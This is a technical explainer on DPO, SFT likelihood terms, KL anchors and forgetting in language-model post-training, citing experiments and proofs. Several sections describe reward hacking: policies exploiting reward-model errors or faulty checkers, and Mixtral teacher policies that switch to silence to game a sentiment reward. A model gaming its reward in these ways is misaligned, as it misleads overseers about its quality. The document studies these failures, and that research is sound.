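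### What DPO saves and what it loses

Reinforcement learning with PPO runs four models (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a model that predicts future reward) and generates rollouts throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and it trains on a fixed dataset.

In exchange, it loses the correction that comes from scoring the policy's own responses. If the toy dataset compares only BB with AA, the loss depends on nothing but the ratio of their probabilities. Both policies below have the best possible ratio, 1.25, and therefore the same loss:

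| Policy | AA | AB | BA | BB | Expected reward | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL optimum | 0.40 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Alternative | 0.04 | 0.404 | 0.506 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.32 |

A policy trained on rollouts would soon learn that AB and BA earn no reward. DPO never samples them, and although its derivation starts with a KL penalty, the final loss does not measure the KL on the policy's own samples. Comparisons involving all four responses would provide the missing information in this example, but no dataset can cover every response a language model might write.

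Labels from an answer checker cause another mismatch. The checker always ranks the correct answer higher, which implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss therefore keeps falling as the policy makes the correct response more probable relative to the incorrect one, for any value of β. In reinforcement learning with the same checker, the reward gap is 1 and the optimum is finite.

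### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to the parameters a language model shares between responses. If every response had its own logit, a small DPO step would always raise the probability of the preferred one.

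In a real model, each token's logit is the product of two vectors, one that represents the text so far and one that belongs to the token. Suppose the token vectors have two entries, one for common one-word answers and one for negation. A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", adjusting only the vector for the text. DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the two token vectors, (1, −1). After a move of (2, −2), the probabilities are:

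| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 80% | 8.9% |
| Yes | (1, −1) | +4 | 15% | 91.1% |
| Never | (0, 2) | −4 | 5% | 0.01% |

"No" is now 870 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, so the loss has fallen. But the negative meaning the two words share cancels in the subtraction, so the update mostly makes the opposite answer more likely.

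Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes".

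For longer responses, they predict displacement from the vectors the model computes at each position. To compute their score, they sum these vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. In a safety experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

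### Adding a likelihood term

The obvious remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response:

L = L(DPO) − (α / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x),

where |y⁺| is the number of tokens. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a positive part, which raises the preferred response, and a negative part, which lowers the rejected one. The two parts have equal weights, and the likelihood term strengthens only the positive part. In the "No" and "Never" example with β = 0.1, a weight α above about 0.15 makes "No" more likely from the first step.

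The term also resolves the ambiguity in the toy dataset, but differently from the original objective. For any positive α, the best policy gives no probability to AB or BA, because they never appear among the preferred responses. BB's probability is then between 55.6%, its share under DPO, and 73.1%, its share of the preferred responses. The reverse-KL optimum would have kept 10% on AB and BA.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They added the human-written solution to the correct set, so that problems the model never solved still had one. The model from the previous round served as the reference.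 Most of the results below are for a single round:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the correct solutions from round one | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose with the likelihood term. SFT alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones, which may be why it gained less. Running SFT before DPO worked less well than applying the two losses together. In the mixed-policy comparisons, by contrast, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did better. Reinforcement learning still scores the policy's own answers after SFT ends, whereas DPO uses a fixed set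 of pairs and can undo what the policy learned from SFT.

Pang and colleagues set α = 1, but they also divided the likelihood term by the response length, which makes its weight on each token small. With β = 0.1 and a 200-token solution, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on each token of the preferred response, and the likelihood term has a weight of 0.005. The likelihood term outweighs DPO only once the policy's implicit reward gives the correct ordering a probability above 95%. It therefore mainly restrains training on pairs that the policy has already learned to separate.

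The loss has since become a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives settings for it in TRL, a widely used training library, with equal weights on the two losses. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it beat plain DPO at training models to flatter users less. But Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term. Removing those pairs avoids the bad updates that the SFT term would otherwise have to counteract.

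### A proof that the likelihood term adds caution

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same loss from a different goal. A learned reward can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in the data, and a policy that maximises it may exploit the errors. They therefore look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model, while penalising reward models that disagree with the labels. The policy maximises, and the choice of reward model minimises,

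η (E[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r),

where L(r) is the reward model's average loss on the preference labels, E_base averages over the responses of a baseline policy and η sets the strength of the pessimism.

Three steps turn this into a training loss:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward model comes first.
2. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is the usual reverse-KL optimum, at which E[r] − β KL equals β log Z.
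3. Write the reward in terms of that policy, as in DPO. Z cancels again, and what remains, apart from a constant, is L(DPO) − ηβ E_base[log π(y|x)].

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of preferred responses as the baseline, which gives the previous section's loss without the division by length.

The proof assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and some limit R and belongs to the class of reward models. The data must cover the baseline and the policy one hopes to match, but not every policy. The swap in the first step also requires a condition close to convexity, which linear reward models satisfy but a neural network of fixed size may not. Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs.

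The bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The theory sets η and β each in proportion to 1/√N, so for a given class of reward models the weight on the SFT term shrinks as 1/N. Practitioners usually keep this weight fixed. The proof therefore supports including an SFT term more than it helps in choosing the term's weight.

A simple example shows both the benefit and the limit of the caution that an SFT term adds to DPO. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the best response beats the second best. The DPO loss is minimized once the second-best response has zero probability, even if half the probability goes to the worst one. With the SFT term, all the probability goes to the best response. But if the single comparison had been between the second-best response and the worst, the combined loss would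 have put all the probability on the second best. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss beat DPO on two common chat benchmarks.

### Reading SFT as reward learning

If DPO hides a reward inside a policy, SFT might do the same. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, a NeurIPS paper, argue that it does. They begin with an objective that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations by some measure of distance, and close to the reference in reverse KL. A standard duality result turns this into a search over rewards:

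minimise over r: E_d[f*(−r)] + max over π of (E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

where E_d averages over demonstrations and the function f* depends on the chosen distance. For total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, they use f*(t) = t. The inner maximum is β log Z. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy cancels Z once more and leaves −β E_d[log π(y|x)] plus a constant, which is the SFT loss. On this reading, SFT and DPO both search among pairs of a reward and the policy that is optimal for it. SFT moves towards the demonstrations, and DPO moves along the difference between preferred and rejected responses.

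The derivation assumes that the starting policy is optimal for some initial reward, which is harmless because the reference is optimal for a constant reward. It also treats the value of a finished response as a constant. The choice of f* is a stronger assumption. For total variation, f*(t) = t holds only while the reward stays within 0.5 of zero, but the derivation does not impose this limit. Without it, the distance is zero when the policy matches the demonstrations exactly and infinite otherwise, so the policy has to copy the demonstrations whatever the reference is. This explains why the KL term has no effect in the final loss.

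The implicit reward measures how much more often the demonstrator writes a response than the starting model did, not how good the response is. If SFT turns the untrained toy student into a copy of the teacher, the log-ratio of the new student to the old one is 1.06 for AA and −0.92 for BB, even though BB is the only correct response.

Wang and colleagues regard the missing KL term as a weakness of SFT and suggest a smaller learning rate as a substitute. They lowered the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. The higher-rate models were public checkpoints from another group, so the runs may have differed in other ways.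 The lower rate did not always come with better results, since Mistral's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 22.6% to 14.9% when both versions were trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model.

Two other distances, which keep the reference in the loss, mostly gave weaker models after SFT but slightly better ones after DPO. For Mistral, the adjusted win rate rose from 21.5% to 23.1% with one and 23.6% with the other. A higher score after SFT therefore doesn't reliably predict which checkpoint will do best after DPO.

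Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, carry the argument down to single tokens. They show that SFT is a case of inverse soft-Q learning, which infers from demonstrations how valuable each action is. Let Qₜ be the logit of the demonstrated token at position t, and let Vₜ be the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary, so that log π(yₜ|hₜ) = Qₜ − Vₜ. For a demonstration of T tokens, the inverse-learning objective is

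Σₜ (Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁) − V₁ = Σₜ (Qₜ − Vₜ) = Σₜ log π(yₜ|hₜ),

with the value after the last token set to zero. The values cancel only if there is no discount on later tokens. The equivalence also needs a linear conjugate, the same assumption that Wang and colleagues make, so that nothing restrains the size of the reward.

To obtain a usable reward, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT:

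reward for token t = log π_SFT(yₜ|hₜ) − log π_half(yₜ|hₜ).

Without the subtraction, every token would have a negative reward and the policy would learn to stop early. When they changed a correct factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens stayed the same. They then trained the SFT model further by policy gradient on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts. The resulting model beat the SFT model on instruction-following benchmarks for all four base models they tried.

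Their guarantees are weaker than the equivalence with SFT. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the equivalence holds only without one. Another theorem guarantees a true improvement only if the gain in the estimated reward exceeds 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the response length. For a 500-token response and an error of 0.01, the gain would have to exceed 10 nats.

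When the practical method includes a KL penalty towards the SFT model, it amounts to the reward extrapolation used in distillation, where the finished SFT model is the teacher and the halfway checkpoint is the reference. It can strengthen both the skills the model was still learning and any bias it was picking up from the demonstrations.

### When two-stage training and direct likelihood training agree

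In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what a reward model and reinforcement learning can add when they use the same preference data as DPO. A reward model trained on that data contains no information beyond it, and samples from the policy add no new human judgements.

They prove that the two routes have the same optimum when the policies and the reward models form matching classes, meaning that every available reward model can be written as the implicit reward of some available policy, and the reverse. Suppose DPO's best policy is π_DPO. The best-fitting reward model is then r̂ = log(π_DPO/π_ref), since both stages maximise the same likelihood over the same functions. Reinforcement learning on r̂ with a KL weight of 1 has the optimum

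π_ref exp(r̂) = π_DPO.

In the toy example, the fitted reward is ln 5 for BB and ln 0.556 for AA, and multiplying the teacher's probabilities by 5 and 0.556 gives back 0.50 and 0.40. The proof requires exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best DPO policy, but it doesn't require any particular amount of data or coverage of the possible responses. When the classes match, a dataset that leaves AB and BA undetermined for DPO also does so for the reward model.

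The result concerns rewards learned from the same labels. A program that checks mathematics answers supplies a new label for every rollout, so reinforcement learning with it gains information that the demonstrations or preferences lacked.

### Why online training still wins in practice

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on summaries of online forum posts, with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so the choice of optimiser could not explain any difference between the two. The offline version trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint.

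With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher across different dataset sizes. One round of online training even improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Online and offline training used the same regularisation, so a difference in how closely they stayed to the reference model seemed unlikely to account for the whole gap between them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries, online training starting from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. However, a round of online training after offline DPO still improved the policy, so access to more varied data did not seem to explain the benefit. Reward models that scored each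 whole response with a single number predicted held-out preferences better than the implicit rewards of policies did, even with the same data and starting point.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only scores finished text, whereas a policy must account for the possible continuations at every token, as with the first token of the toy optimum. If training finds simple reward models from fewer examples, the two-stage route searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Reinforcement learning then converts the simple reward model into a policy.

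This explanation predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. One test limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost no continuations to anticipate, and the gain from online training fell to about one percentage point. In another, the reward was the word overlap with a particular human summary. Online training gave no improvement there, since a judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. A much smaller reward model also ranked summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, as expected if judging is easy.

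These tests are sensible, but they all use one task and one family of models. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any improvement. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but they leave that test to others.

### Training on demonstrations and preferences together

One way to combine the two kinds of data is to turn demonstrations into preferences. SPIN (2024) treats each demonstration as the preferred response and one of the model's own responses as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the loss is linear in the difference between the two, instead of passing it through the sigmoid, the average gradient is exactly the SFT gradient. The rejected responses come from the policy itself, so the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero and add only noise. Any benefit on average must therefore come from the sigmoid,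 which reduces the weight on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

Another way is to optimise both losses. Pang and colleagues did this successfully, but Wang and colleagues could not make it work for chat. They minimised the SFT loss plus λ times the DPO loss, where λ was a weight that they doubled or halved to keep the accuracy on preference pairs near a target. Every setting they tried gave poor results. They then divided both datasets into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO, measuring the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each stage:

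| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 8.2% |

Each return to SFT erased much or all of the previous DPO stage's gains, and the last DPO stage recovered nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in their setting, though they expect better results where the demonstrations are closer to ideal behaviour.

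The learning rates may be part of the problem. The usual rate for SFT is forty times the usual rate for DPO, so if the alternating runs used those rates, one SFT stage could have changed the model much more than the DPO stage before it. The alternating runs also took their demonstrations and preferred responses from separate collections, so the two losses trained the model towards different text. Pang and colleagues instead applied both losses to the same correct solutions, most of which the model had written itself.

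## What the imitation term protects against

Developers add a KL or likelihood term mainly because a policy trained on reward alone may exploit errors in the reward or lose abilities that the reward does not measure. How well the term limits these problems depends on the kind of error and the choice of reference model.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model trained on preference labels only approximates what people want, so a policy can raise its measured reward while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and graded the policy's answers with the large model.

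As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL from the start, the large model's score followed

score = d (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the smaller reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for instance, the score peaks at a KL of 20 nats and is back at its starting level at 148.

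A KL penalty did not improve this curve. Runs with different penalties had the same true score at the same KL, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. DPO-type methods also overoptimize, even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

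The right amount of KL depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for true rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

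Tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. These tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory also predicts that the true reward will level off rather than fall, because the proof uses the best possible estimate of the reward given the labels, and optimising that estimate harder cannot reduce the true reward on average. A fall therefore points to systematic errors in the reward model.

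### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a very small KL doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the measured reward, where the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, yet be no more useful than the reference.

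Suppose the reference writes a response that the reward model overrates by more than t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy raises that probability to 1/√t and keeps all other relative probabilities the same. Errors above t average 1.5t, which gives:

| t | Probability under reference | Probability under new policy | Gain in measured reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
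| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |

If the overrated responses are no better than the rest, true quality stays the same. The KL is roughly the new probability of the overrated responses times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, and the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for the falling probability. With a light tail, where an error above t has probability e⁻ᵗ, the same three policies would have KLs of about 9.7, 100 and 1,000 nats. A heavy tail also makes the normalising constant Z infinite for every positive λ, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

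The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL of 13.4 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavier tails.

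Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This makes the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are linked, so that the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse.

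Pass-or-fail rewards have no tail, so this failure cannot happen with an answer checker. But a policy can still exploit a faulty checker, because the reverse-KL optimum raises the odds of any rare output that passes, whether it is a correct answer or an exploit.

A likelihood term is a weaker safeguard against reward exploits than a reverse KL. It leaves the policy freer to go beyond the demonstrations, which is useful if the reward is accurate but also lets the policy exploit a flawed one. Suppose a policy copies the demonstrator half the time and writes an exploit the other half. If the demonstrator never writes the exploit, the forward KL, which the likelihood term minimizes, is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL is infinite. If the demonstrator writes it once in a million responses, the reverse KL is still 6.2 nats.

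### References that are unsure what a person would do

The reference model in most RLHF work imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator gives a much weaker guarantee than staying close to the people it imitates. An imitator has to give some probability to actions that a person would never take, because its data cannot rule them out.

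Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.01. The imitator looks accurate, since the KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that always takes the action has a KL of 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a limit of 5 nats on that KL would allow the policy, even though its KL from the person is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program imitates people until some unprecedented event occurs and then maximises reward. Until the event, it predicts the data exactly as well as a program that always imitates people, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the ideal imitator still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of about 2⁻²⁰ after the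 event. A policy can therefore switch to that behaviour and continue it indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained policies based on the language model Mixtral to play a schoolteacher in a written conversation. The reward was how positive the pupil's replies sounded, and the KL for the whole conversation was limited to 10 nats for one policy and 20 for the other. The policies used much of the allowed KL early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing. The pupil often said nothing in reply, which earned a neutral score. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time over those of the 10-nat policy, and 89% of the time over those of the 20-nat policy.

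Ten nats over a 256-token conversation is about 0.04 nats per token, so a policy can behave completely differently while its KL per token stays low. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can amplify a simple pattern with only a small increase in KL, but it does not test the theorem, which describes an imitator far more thorough than any language model.

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend abandoning the KL limit. If the limit were on total variation distance instead, only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even with a perfect reference. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the person. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. However,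 there is no practical way to build this imitator yet.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, even without a KL term. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tried many settings for each method. When both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning largely preserved scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them substantially.

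The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96%, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, which reinforces correct responses that the model already produces. Suppose AA and BB are both correct in the toy example, and a model starts with the teacher's probabilities. Keeping only the correct responses in their original proportions gives AA 88% and BB 12%, for a reverse KL of 0.20 nats from the starting model. SFT on demonstrations that are all BB produces an equally accurate model, but its reverse KL is 2.30 nats.

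Policy gradients provably converge to the closest fully correct policy if the reward is pass-or-fail and the possible policies form a convex set. The policies a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set. In the earlier experiment with 1s and 2s, the model dropped one of two equally rewarded answers, so training does not always preserve the original proportions.

Still, two of their experiments suggest that the source of the training text matters more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a policy gradient that used only correct rollouts behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learned from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

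Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on the others. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Bansal and colleagues, who averaged SFT and reinforcement learning updates, found that SFT alone lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning barely changed them.

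### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues report that forgetting did not always follow the KL in their experiments. When they ran SFT on the starting model's own correct responses, the model still forgot a great deal. This result is especially hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, because those responses come from the fully correct distribution closest in KL to the starting model. Generating new responses before each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting. Overfitting to the fixed sample may explain the result, since SFT needed a high learning rate to do well on the target task.

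Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found the expected pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where SFT produced both the largest KL and the most forgetting. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, despite having a larger KL.

Such exceptions are possible because a KL measured on the new task does not directly limit changes on old ones. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound that uses the KL measured on the old task's prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most the average of √(2 KL) over those prompts. If the KL is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the average score can change by at most 20 percentage points.

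Training usually computes the KL penalty only on prompts for the new task, so the penalty protects other abilities indirectly at best. The likelihood term in InstructGPT used general text, which may be why it recovered lost benchmark performance better than a larger KL coefficient β did.

The training target also affects how much a model forgets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* compares forward KL to new data alone with reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the result of this comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. In the theoretical model used for the comparison, mixing old data into the SFT set prevents the complete loss of old behaviour.

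### Anchors and teachers

Less movement during training may also produce better teachers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, trained teachers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and distilled each one back into a fresh copy of that model. Teachers trained with reinforcement learning had moved their weights only 0.20 to 0.37 times as far as SFT teachers with broadly similar scores. The table shows results on smartphone tasks, where the original model succeeded 17.7% of the time:

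| Teacher's training | Weight change | Teacher's success | Student's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.271 | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 1.765 | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.528 | 23.4% | 24.2% |

The ranking fits the idea that a student learns more easily from a teacher close to its starting point. But the gap between the best and worst students was only 15 successes in 351 attempts, and the researchers picked each student's best checkpoint using the same test. In the other two domains, the gaps were below one percentage point. The study also did not measure forgetting, which weight changes predicted poorly in *RL's Razor*.

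An anchor to the starting model limits drift but also preserves that model's faults. Imitating a separate teacher passes on the teacher's faults. In the earlier multi-teacher experiments, for example, the specialist teachers passed on their weakness on harder problems. The match between teacher and student also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from a Qwen3 teacher caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model.

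A teacher that has learned to exploit a reward is especially risky if training uses the same reward again. Suppose only the exploit earns the reward, and λ = ln 9. If the reference model produces the exploit once in a million responses, the reverse-KL optimum produces it nine times in a million. If the reference is a teacher that produces it 10% of the time, the optimum produces it 50% of the time.

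A developer could split the same total KL weight equally between the anchor and the teacher. The reference distribution would then be the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other responses, the exploit's probability at the optimum would be about 0.3%. But the anchor would equally reduce the probability of useful behaviour that only the teacher has learned.
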